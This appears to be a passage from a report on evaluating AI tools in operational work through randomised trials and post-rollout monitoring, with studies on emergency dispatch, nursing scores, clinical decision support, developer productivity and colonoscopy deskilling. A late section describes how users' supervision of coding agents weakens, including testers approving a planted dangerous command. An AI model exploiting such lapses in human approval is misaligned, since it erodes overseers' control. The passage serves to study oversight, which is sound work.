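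| Clusters | Alerts in each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 analysts | 100 | 2.98 | About 1,340 |
| 20 analysts | 200 | 4.98 | About 800 |
| 4 sites | 1,000 | 20.98 | About 190 |

With four sites and a within-site correlation of 0.02, even a million alerts would provide no more information than 200 independent ones (4 ÷ 0.02). Recruiting more people or sites therefore usually helps more than running the trial for longer. The correlation differs between people and sites, so evaluators should estimate it from the baseline.

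### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised individual emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learning model analysed each call and estimated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or hid it. The trial enrolled 654 calls that a national registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests.

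| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by dispatchers | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better.

The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. It had detected 84.1% in an earlier test on stored calls. That test of the model alone accurately predicted how the model would perform live, but not how well dispatchers and the model would perform together.

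A ceiling effect explains part of the result. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their earlier study. But they randomised only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without seeing an alert, so even perfect recognition would have gained only 9.5 points.

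Dispatchers also missed 22 arrests despite the alerts. They had some reason to be sceptical, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. Heeding every alert would have led to 54 more arrests being recognised across both groups, but it would also have required 1,519 more full emergency responses. This is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7% more urgent ambulance dispatches overall. An ambulance service might well accept this trade-off, but it would have to decide that as an organisation, because a dispatcher who sees mostly false alerts has little reason to accept it alone.

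The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and applied this learning to other calls. The researchers also wish they had trained the dispatchers more. Today's speech models could probably produce fewer false alerts, but a trial that randomises only flagged calls would still have little room to show an improvement if dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests in those calls.

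### An early-warning score built from nurses' records

A warning about a hospital patient can affect several nurses and doctors, so it makes sense to randomise whole wards. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) did this with 74 units in four American hospitals, each for a year, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Half the units received the CONCERN score and the rest continued as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

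CONCERN's main input is what nurses do. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), the supplement to the published paper, gives two examples. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six, or may withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90. The model uses such patterns from the past 24 hours to update a green, yellow or red score each hour. Every nurse and prescriber on the unit can see the score in the patient list. Nurses also write down their concerns, but colleagues rarely read these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The tool may therefore help mainly by passing a nurse's worry on to the rest of the team.

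This makes the score unusually sensitive to how nurses respond to it. If they check patients less often because the score is green, the model loses the signal it depends on, and if they check more often because it is red, the extra checks may keep it red. Silent running could not have revealed this problem. Rossetti explains that the original plan allowed the team to update the model every three months, partly because nurses' records might change in response to it. After an interim analysis at the first site, the team decided no update was necessary.

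| Outcome | Units with the score | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | About 9% shorter |

(The counts come from 33,024 stays with the score and 27,869 without. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% shorter stay, which does not match their averages.)

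These results are impressive, but the trial randomised only 74 units, which left 9 intensive care units with the score and 12 without it. More patients die in intensive care, so the raw death counts are not directly comparable and the result depends on the statistical adjustment.

Patients also moved between units with and without the score. Rossetti and colleagues therefore dropped a planned analysis by unit and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient could benefit from an early warning in one unit and then count towards usual care in the next.

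The third complication is that the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. Someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. A tool that speeds up transfers could reduce recorded deaths without saving anyone. By the adjusted ratios, the units with the score had roughly 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths than expected. The counting rule could explain the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all the extra transferred patients later died, which seems unlikely. Still, a count of all hospital deaths would be more convincing.

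If the score works by getting patients transferred to intensive care earlier, hospitals also need room for them there. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical website JournalFeed, recommends expanding intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. An older study, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, randomised 571 patients at one hospital to have their alerts either sent to a rapid response team or hidden. Transfers to intensive care were almost the same in both groups, at 17.8% and 18.2%, so an algorithm that recognises deteriorating patients does not necessarily change what happens to them.

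### An AI check on consultations in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a second version that runs in the background. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell signals advice, and a red warning stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

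Penda made several changes to the tool's design after watching people use it. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the tool now checks each section of the notes as the clinician leaves it. Penda added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was coming. In early tests, the tool also gave too many red warnings about missing medical history, which risked teaching people to ignore them.

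From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. The main measure of use was the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, which meant that clinicians with the tool were mostly not acting on it.

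Observers who shadowed clinicians at every clinic found that one cause was responses coming too late, because so many people were using the tool at once. This had not happened in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed colleagues as champions and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

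Independent physicians then rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The faster responses and the coaching probably contributed to the better results after the first month, but clinicians had also had more practice. Penda did not randomise the coaching separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The trial therefore measured the tool plus an intensive support programme, and a clinic that installs only the software would probably see less benefit.

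The raters also judged only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more may improve the notes more than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In the group with the tool, the share of visits where the first check gave a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, as clinicians began avoiding mistakes before the tool could point them out. If Penda had randomised visits instead of clinicians, the clinicians would have carried these habits into visits without the tool, and the measured benefit would have shrunk.

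### A larger test of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested whether patients got better, in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. They assumed a design effect of 1.5 when planning the trial, so their target of 9,000 patients was equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones.

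Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients were in the control group and only 90 had a clinician with the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and correctly said that it was not statistically significant, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

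The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes. A co-author told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is plausible, but the confidence interval is also consistent with a fairly large benefit.

Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. Penda's existing audits and guidelines may also have left less room for improvement.

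Experts did rate the notes better in the group with the tool, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) takes its headline from this secondary result. Anyone deciding whether to buy the tool should start with the primary outcome, which the researchers named in advance.

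### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest example of people misjudging how much a tool helps them comes from software development, although it is not operational work in the sense used here. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks before the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. If they had listed the tasks afterwards, they could have split their work into more or smaller tasks when they had AI.

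The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out why. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including unreliable output and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left the AI less to add. They treat this analysis as suggestive, because the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

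The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved greatly since, so the 19% is not a reliable estimate of a current tool's effect. The gap between people's perceived and measured speed is the more durable lesson.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But the trial had a serious selection problem. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection problem worse.

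Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40. The average saving is 34%. If the developer keeps 30 of the tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 70 is only about 19%. Even perfect randomisation of those 70 tasks would not correct this 15-point underestimate.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20% after filling in the missing tasks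 and developers with assumed values, deliberately chosen to favour a large speed-up.

There is no easy solution. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. An employer has more options because it controls access to the tool. The security centre could randomise the order in which analysts receive it, so that everyone gets it within a few months and nobody has to give it up. It could also take alerts straight from the queue, so analysts cannot hold any back. These options work best before people get used to the tool. (Separating the effects of first use from those of long use needs additional groups.)

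Randomising tasks also misses extra work for colleagues. The METR trial counted the developers' own time, including changes they made after review, but not the reviewers' time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose, but review time, bugs and incidents rose several times faster. That was not a randomised comparison, so AI may not have caused all of these increases. A trial that randomised whole teams could measure how much AI contributed.

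### How to read a null result

A null result means that the trial found no statistically significant difference, not that the tool has no effect. The first thing to check is the confidence interval. If it includes benefits large enough to justify buying the tool, as in the later Penda trial, the trial was too small to rule them out. A null result can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. This is a real possibility when a tool helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, as in the nurse experiment.

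If the interval does rule out a worthwhile benefit, evaluators need to find out where the benefit was lost. For a tool that flags hazards, and if people handle everything else as before, the number of extra hazards dealt with is

hazards people would miss × share of these the tool flags × share of those flags people act on × share where someone can still respond in time

Here are some invented numbers for 100 hazards:

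| Situation | Missed without the tool | Flagged | Acted on | Response possible | Extra hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tool | 20 | 75% | 80% | 100% | 12 |
| Weak tool | 20 | 10% | 80% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Ignored output | 20 | 75% | 10% | 100% | 1.5 |
| No spare capacity | 20 | 75% | 80% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 75% | 80% | 100% | 1.2 |

A trial of moderate size would probably give a null result in every situation except the first, but the null results need different responses. A better model helps only if the tool is weak. If people ignore the output, the organisation should look at false alarms, timing and training. If the response team can isolate only three machines a night, it needs more staff before more alerts will help. If performance is already near its ceiling, the organisation may not need the tool, or may need it only on busy nights or for new recruits.

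Evaluators can measure the first two factors by running the tool in the control group without showing people its output. The logs show which hazards people missed and whether the tool would have flagged them. Records from the group with the tool show how often people acted, and the response team's queue shows whether anyone was free to help.

In the dispatcher trial, dispatchers without alerts missed 9.5% of the arrests, and those with alerts missed 6.9%. The model had flagged all of these arrests because of how the researchers selected the calls, so alerts could have prevented every miss. They prevented about a quarter, though the whole difference could be due to chance. If the estimate is right, the gain was small both because dispatchers already recognised most arrests without alerts and because they ignored some of the alerts they received. The trial measured recognition rather than survival,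 so it can't show whether a shortage of ambulances would have been a problem.

### Why a trial needs observers

Trial data can show that people did not act on an output, but rarely why. Blomberg and colleagues recorded every call and knew to the second when each alert appeared, yet they could only suggest that dispatchers lacked confidence in the model. An observer beside the dispatchers might have seen whether they noticed the alert, were busy questioning the caller, or had already decided it was false. At Penda, shadowing clinicians for a few weeks revealed the slow responses while there was still time to fix them. Without the shadowing, the study might have ended with a null result and a wrong conclusion about the model.

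Positive results need explaining too. The CONCERN trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes plans to monitor how staff used the score and survey them about whether they understood and trusted it. A hospital that wants to copy the result would also need to know what people did after a score turned red. If the benefit came from doctors reaching the bedside sooner, a hospital with few doctors at night may not get the same benefit.

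Observers should spend equal time with both groups, so that being watched affects both equally. They also need to look for contamination, such as an analyst who has the summaries reading one aloud to a colleague who doesn't. If observation leads to changes in the tool, as it did at Penda, evaluators should analyse the results from before and after each change separately. It is usually better to make such changes in a trial run and leave the tool unchanged during the main comparison.

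## Measuring how use and skill change with exposure

People keep changing how they use a tool long after a trial has begun, so a result from the first week may not hold in the sixth month. An analyst who checks every summary at first may stop checking after fifty in a row have been right (over-reliance), or may stop reading them after too many false alarms (alert fatigue). The analyst may also learn which summaries to trust, and so get more out of the tool. The analyst's skill at working without the tool may fade from lack of practice, or improve because the analyst has learned from the tool what to look for.

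Most experimenters don't measure how use and skill change with exposure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials from papers published since January 2023. Every trial included people who used an algorithm's help more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) addressed how its effect might change with repeated use or last after the help ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and screening, and one person corrected the data it extracted. In a typical trial, each person made 28 decisions, slightly fewer than an analyst in the triage example makes in one night.

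### Four effects of exposure

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, all measured at the same point in time. Suppose it is the sixth month, and let the letters stand for the share of alerts that analysts would judge correctly with four different histories:

- N: they have never had the tool
- F: they are using it for the first time
- L: they have had it all along
- R: they had it all along and have just lost it

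| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | F − N | 80% − 70% = +10 points |
| Habituation effect | L − F | 76% − 80% = −4 points |
| Global (overall) effect | L − N | 76% − 70% = +6 points |
| Skilling effect | R − N | 64% − 70% = −6 points |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, which here is 10 − 4 = 6. The tool still helps after long use, but less than it helps a newcomer. Analysts who lose it do worse than if they had never had it.

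A conventional trial that compares people who always have the tool with people who never do would measure only the 6 points. The other figures are useful for deciding what to do next. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as here, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing the output only in the cases where it is most likely to help. If the tool does harm at first but habituation is positive, people need either practice before they use it on real cases or an interface that is easier to learn.

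The reason people changed can't be inferred from the signs alone, since over-reliance and alert fatigue could both produce the −4. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Staged cases can also help because, compared with newcomers, over-reliant analysts accept more of the wrong summaries and analysts with alert fatigue reject more of the correct ones.

Comparing the tool's benefit in the first week with its benefit in the sixth month does not isolate habituation, because other things also change in that time. Suppose that in the first week analysts got 66% right without the tool and 80% with it, a gain of 14 points. By the sixth month they get 70% right without it and 76% with it, a gain of 6. Habituation accounts for only 4 of the 8 points lost, the drop from 80% to 76% with the tool. The other 4 come from analysts' improvement without the tool, perhaps through ordinary experience,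 which leaves the tool less to add.

A negative skilling effect is most obvious during an outage, but it can also matter while the tool is working, because analysts need some of the same skill to notice a wrong summary. Part of the −4 may therefore have the same cause as the −6.

### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people or sites start using the tool at randomly chosen times. The double version adds people who have it from the beginning and lose it at randomly chosen times, as well as groups who always or never have it. Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case error. For 100 analysts and three periods, their formulas give roughly these numbers:

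| Group | Analysts | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Correct in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23 | No tool | No tool | No tool | 70% |
| Always | 19 | Tool | Tool | Tool | 76% |
| Start in period 2 | 16 | No tool | Tool | Tool | Not used |
| Start in period 3 | 18 | No tool | No tool | Tool | 80% |
| Stop in period 2 | 11 | Tool | No tool | No tool | Not used |
| Stop in period 3 | 13 | Tool | Tool | No tool | 64% |

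The four numbers in the example come from the last column, and the equivalent numbers for period 2 come from the groups that switch in that period. Wang and Baiocchi assume that each person makes one decision per period. If a period lasts two months, evaluators should count only the first few shifts after each switch, because the newcomers have had two months of practice by the end of the period.

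The double wedge is much less precise than a simple two-group trial. Suppose analysts' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the centre gave the tool to 50 analysts and withheld it from 50, the 95% confidence interval for the overall effect would be about ±4 points, narrow enough to distinguish a gain of 6 from no gain. In period 3 of the double wedge, only 42 analysts contribute to that comparison, and the interval widens to about ±6. The interval for the skilling effect is about ±7, so a loss of 6 points could be due to chance. Narrowing that interval to ±3 would take about 500 analysts.

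An organisation that only wants answers for the sixth month can drop the groups that switch earlier and keep four: those that always have the tool, never have it, start in month six, and stop in month six. Wang and Baiocchi advise trials with few participants to consider the conventional design, and would use theirs mainly where a pilot or other evidence suggests that behaviour will change. Losing the tool may also make some people leave the trial, much as METR's developers refused to work without AI.

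### Why randomising each case gives a biased answer

If a coin toss decides whether an analyst sees a summary for each alert, every analyst gets about half the exposure that full use would bring. The trial then measures people who are half used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi worked out the resulting error for three simplified patterns of behaviour. Here are their formulas applied to a long trial of a tool that is right 80% of the time (the changes in agreement are invented):

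| Pattern | Extra agreement with the tool at first | Extra agreement after constant use | True gain in accuracy | Gain the trial would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | 10 points | 30 points | 18 points | 12 points |
| Alert fatigue | 30 points | 20 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| Better-judged use | 10 points | 20 points when the tool is right, none when it is wrong | 16 points | 11 points |

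In the first row, each extra point of agreement with the tool adds 0.8 points of accuracy from cases where the tool is right and subtracts 0.2 from cases where it is wrong, a net gain of 0.6. Full exposure raises agreement by 30 points, so accuracy rises by 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. With half the exposure, agreement rises by only 20 points and accuracy by 12. Over-reliance raises accuracy here because the tool is usually right, so an evaluator who looks only at average accuracy would not notice that people have also become worse at catching the tool's errors.

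A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but imprecise one. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, the double wedge needed more than about 175 participants to give the better estimate of the overall effect when long exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and more than about 3,700 when it raised agreement by 5. In their simulations of alert fatigue, it needed about 5,800 even with the strongest change. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. For a trial of that size, the best argument for the double wedge is that randomising each case gives no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

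### A tool that changes during the trial

The design rests on several assumptions. Operators must not influence each other, as they would if they shared tips or competed for the same intensive care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in that case, but few organisations have enough sites for six groups. People must not change their behaviour in anticipation of a switch, so it is better not to tell analysts months ahead that they will lose the tool. The tool must also affect each case only through the decision of the person handling it.

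The assumption most likely to fail is that the tool gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models don't fit this assumption, because they give long free-text answers that depend on what the user asks and can adapt as they accumulate information about that user. Vendors also often replace the models.

Suppose a vendor updates the summarising model in month four. Comparing long-term users with newcomers in month six is still fair, because both groups have the new model and their start dates were random. But the long-term users formed some of their habits while using the old model. If the old model often invented addresses, they may still check every address, even though the new one rarely gets one wrong. The measured habituation effect then applies to people who have used both models, and poorly predicts how staff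 who use only the new model will behave.

If the centre cannot keep the same version throughout the trial, evaluators should start a new group after each major update, so they can measure the current model's effect on people with no habits from earlier versions.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill in live work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

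Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

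| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This observational study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths for that reason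 alone. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

The patients differed too, but age probably explains little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a drop of 6 percentage points, the share of older patients would have to fall by nearly 30 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

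*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another published objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about 20%, similar to the proportional drop in the main measure, though it could be due to chance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did not change.

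Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Behaviour can change faster than skills decay. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people were more likely to give up on problems after only brief help from AI. The Polish doctors also still used the tool on other days, so they may have kept looking for its markings when it was off.

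### Later evidence on lost skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the tool away completely. (Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The measure was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

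| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one but allows a fall of about 5 points. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may occur while doctors are using AI in their other examinations and fade once they stop. That would fit both studies. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

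The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning, and their last phase came, on average, well over a year after their first. If ordinary practice had raised their rate by 5 points and the AI had lowered it by 5, the study would have shown no change. Detecting the AI's effect would require a comparison group of similar doctors who never had the tool. This is why the skilling effect compares R with N instead of comparing people with their earlier selves.

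*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection did not decline in examinations without AI, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill here too.

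Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists is unlikely, though a temporary drop on days without AI remains plausible. They are weak evidence about other work, because the effect seems to depend on the kind of help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which school students who had unrestricted AI help with mathematics later did worse alone than students who had never had it. A version designed to guide students through the problems largely avoided this. Similarly, a triage tool that gives a verdict might affect skill differently from one that lists what to check.

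Field reports can suggest what to measure. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy with an AI tool describe fading manual skills, and some clinicians deferred to the tool's suggestions even when their own experience suggested otherwise. The evidence includes an informal exercise in which a couple of planners made a plan from scratch, with no comparison group. An evaluator could turn this into a proper test by randomly assigning planners to start using the tool early or late and giving both groups the same cases to plan without it.

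### How people supervise coding agents over time

Exposure also changes how people supervise AI agents. In February 2026, Anthropic published usage data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At that time, its default settings required users to approve each action, but they could let it proceed without asking, known as auto-approval. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which reports the figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

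Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. Anthropic's own report, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some users may be changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The comparison between new and experienced users therefore does not measure a habituation effect in Wang and Baiocchi's sense.

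Supervision could have fallen even though interruptions per turn rose. Suppose an agent takes 4 actions per turn for new users and 12 for experienced users, who let it run for longer. New users' five interruptions per 100 turns would then be 1.25 per 100 actions, while experienced users' nine would be 0.75. New users can also stop a bad action without interrupting, by refusing approval.

Usage logs don't show whether people intervened in the right places. Two supervisors could each review 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and each reject 30, with one rejecting 8 of the dangerous actions and the other rejecting 1. Both would have an approval rate of 97%, the same rate as in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks so high a rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they do, because most of the commands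 were probably safe. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't accept everything.

Measuring the quality of supervision requires knowing which actions are dangerous. In the same article, Anthropic describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was about. Partway through, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

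Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it may reflect tiredness or boredom that a break would cure. It doesn't show how the same people would do after six months. Testers who handled more than 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve them from the start. The security centre could test both possibilities before letting an agent isolate machines on its own. It would randomise when analysts start using the agent, then give newcomers and long-term users the same simulated shift, with one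 dangerous request placed at random among the first 100. If long-term users missed it more often even near the start of the shift, tiredness would not explain the difference.

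## Continuing the evaluation after rollout

When an organisation approves a tool, the evidence covers one version of it, used by particular people on particular cases. All of these soon change. The vendor updates the model, attackers try new methods, experienced analysts leave, and those who remain find quicker ways of working. Analysts at the triage desk might phone the owners of half the machines in the first month and hardly any by the sixth, without anyone having decided on the change.

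Some of these changes are hard for the people doing the work to notice. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical AI tool, and reports findings from four deployments. In New York, a model that predicts missed appointments ranked patients up to 13% less accurately during severe weather. In a Swiss intensive care unit, a model's estimated risk of circulatory failure fell from 0.18 when the latest laboratory test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even in patients who deteriorated within eight hours. The estimates partly reflected doctors' tendency to order more tests when they are worried. Clinicians might therefore be reassured by a low score that meant only that the data were old. An earlier test on stored data had found only a minor effect, because it excluded moments when important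 measurements were missing.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers monitor changes in the tool and that the organisations using it monitor the safety of the work. It warns that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough. For example, analysts at the triage desk can't complain about a missing fact if they never learn it was missing.

### Which signals to track

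*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals for overseeing clinical AI, including overrides, processing times, near misses and software updates. It recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after incidents, updates or sudden changes in performance. The triage centre could track five signals:

| Signal | How to collect it | What a change could mean |
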